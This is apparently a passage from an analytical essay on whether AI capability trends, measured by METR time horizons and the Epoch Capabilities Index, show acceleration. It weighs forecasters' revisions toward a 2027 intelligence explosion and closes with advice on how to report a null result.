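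Whether Mythos Preview was on trend depends on which trend line is used. Anthropic's version of the index put it 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models. Even if the model was on the industry's trend, a single score is weak evidence against acceleration. If the industry's pace had doubled two months before the release, the score would have been only about 2.5 points higher, which is within the usual error of about 3 points either way. An on-trend score is therefore evidence against a huge leap in general capability, but not against a recent change of slope.

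Marcus is right that 50% success is a low bar for many purposes, and the METR author agrees that some tasks are worth automating only above 98%. But if the horizon at 98% success stays a fixed fraction of the horizon at 50%, the choice of threshold affects only the level of the trend, not its shape. The point about symbolic tools concerns the cause of the gains. It matters to someone who predicted that larger models alone would be enough, but a test for upward curvature counts gains from any source.

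Without a date, the claim that "exponentials always plateau" is compatible with any data, including ten more years of rapid growth, just as a prediction of take-off is if its date can always be postponed. The evidence for an imminent plateau is also mixed. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted a power law that could curve either way and found no support for slower-than-exponential growth, but an S-curve with a ceiling fitted about equally well.

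The AI Futures Project moved in the other direction, judging in August that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Second Thoughts had argued that an earlier estimate of 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's measured uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A defender of the scenario replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. None of these percentages shows whether the trend has bent, because a series can run behind a scenario and still be speeding up.

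METR's November report greatly changed the group's view. The title of its next update included the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland moved his median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI system that could take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. It named the METR report as its biggest single source of evidence.

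A large revision was reasonable. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which at a slope ratio of 1.9 means that AI had raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. The August estimates of coding uplift imply a factor of at most 1.3. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that occurred. How far a result with a 4% chance should shift a forecast depends on whether it was more likely under a rival view. Suppose a forecaster gave the result a 4% chance overall, but a 25% chance if feedback was strong, and thought there was a 10% chance of strong feedback. Strong feedback then accounts for 2.5 of the 4 percentage points, so the forecaster's belief in it should rise from 10% to about 63%.

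The conclusion about 2027 needs three further assumptions, each less certain than the headline figure. The first is that the measured doubling is real. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the estimated ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

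The forecast also assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR thinks it did, but believes other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

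Finally, an intelligence explosion requires the slope to keep rising. If the pace doubled once and then held steady, the trend would have only a single break. METR calls continued acceleration a significant risk because it found no strong bottleneck or diminishing returns, but that is weaker evidence than observing a second rise in the slope. Another year of Anthropic's scores could help distinguish a stable new pace from one that is still increasing.

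The blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of these revisions but thinks some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year somewhat below 50%. He also asks why forecasters needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. One good reason is that METR's conclusions came from outside the companies.

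The null result in the public ECI records does not rule out a doubling in Anthropic's unreleased models or a general plateau that begins in 2027, so neither the sceptical nor the alarmed conclusion follows from it.

### How to report a null

A reader can work out all this only if the report of the null contains enough information. "AI progress is not accelerating" omits the series, the period and the size of bend that the test could have missed. A good report names all three, then lists the regimes that predicted the same result. It should also mention any assumption that narrows the interval, such as independent errors. For the public ECI records, one sentence is enough:

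> We found no significant change of slope in October 2025 among the 15 released reasoning models that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between September 2024 and September 2026. Assuming independent errors, the 90% interval allows a later slope of up to 1.5 times the earlier one. The result does not rule out a speed-up within that range, one that began after mid-2026, one confined to unreleased models or untested kinds of work, or any regime whose start condition has not yet occurred.
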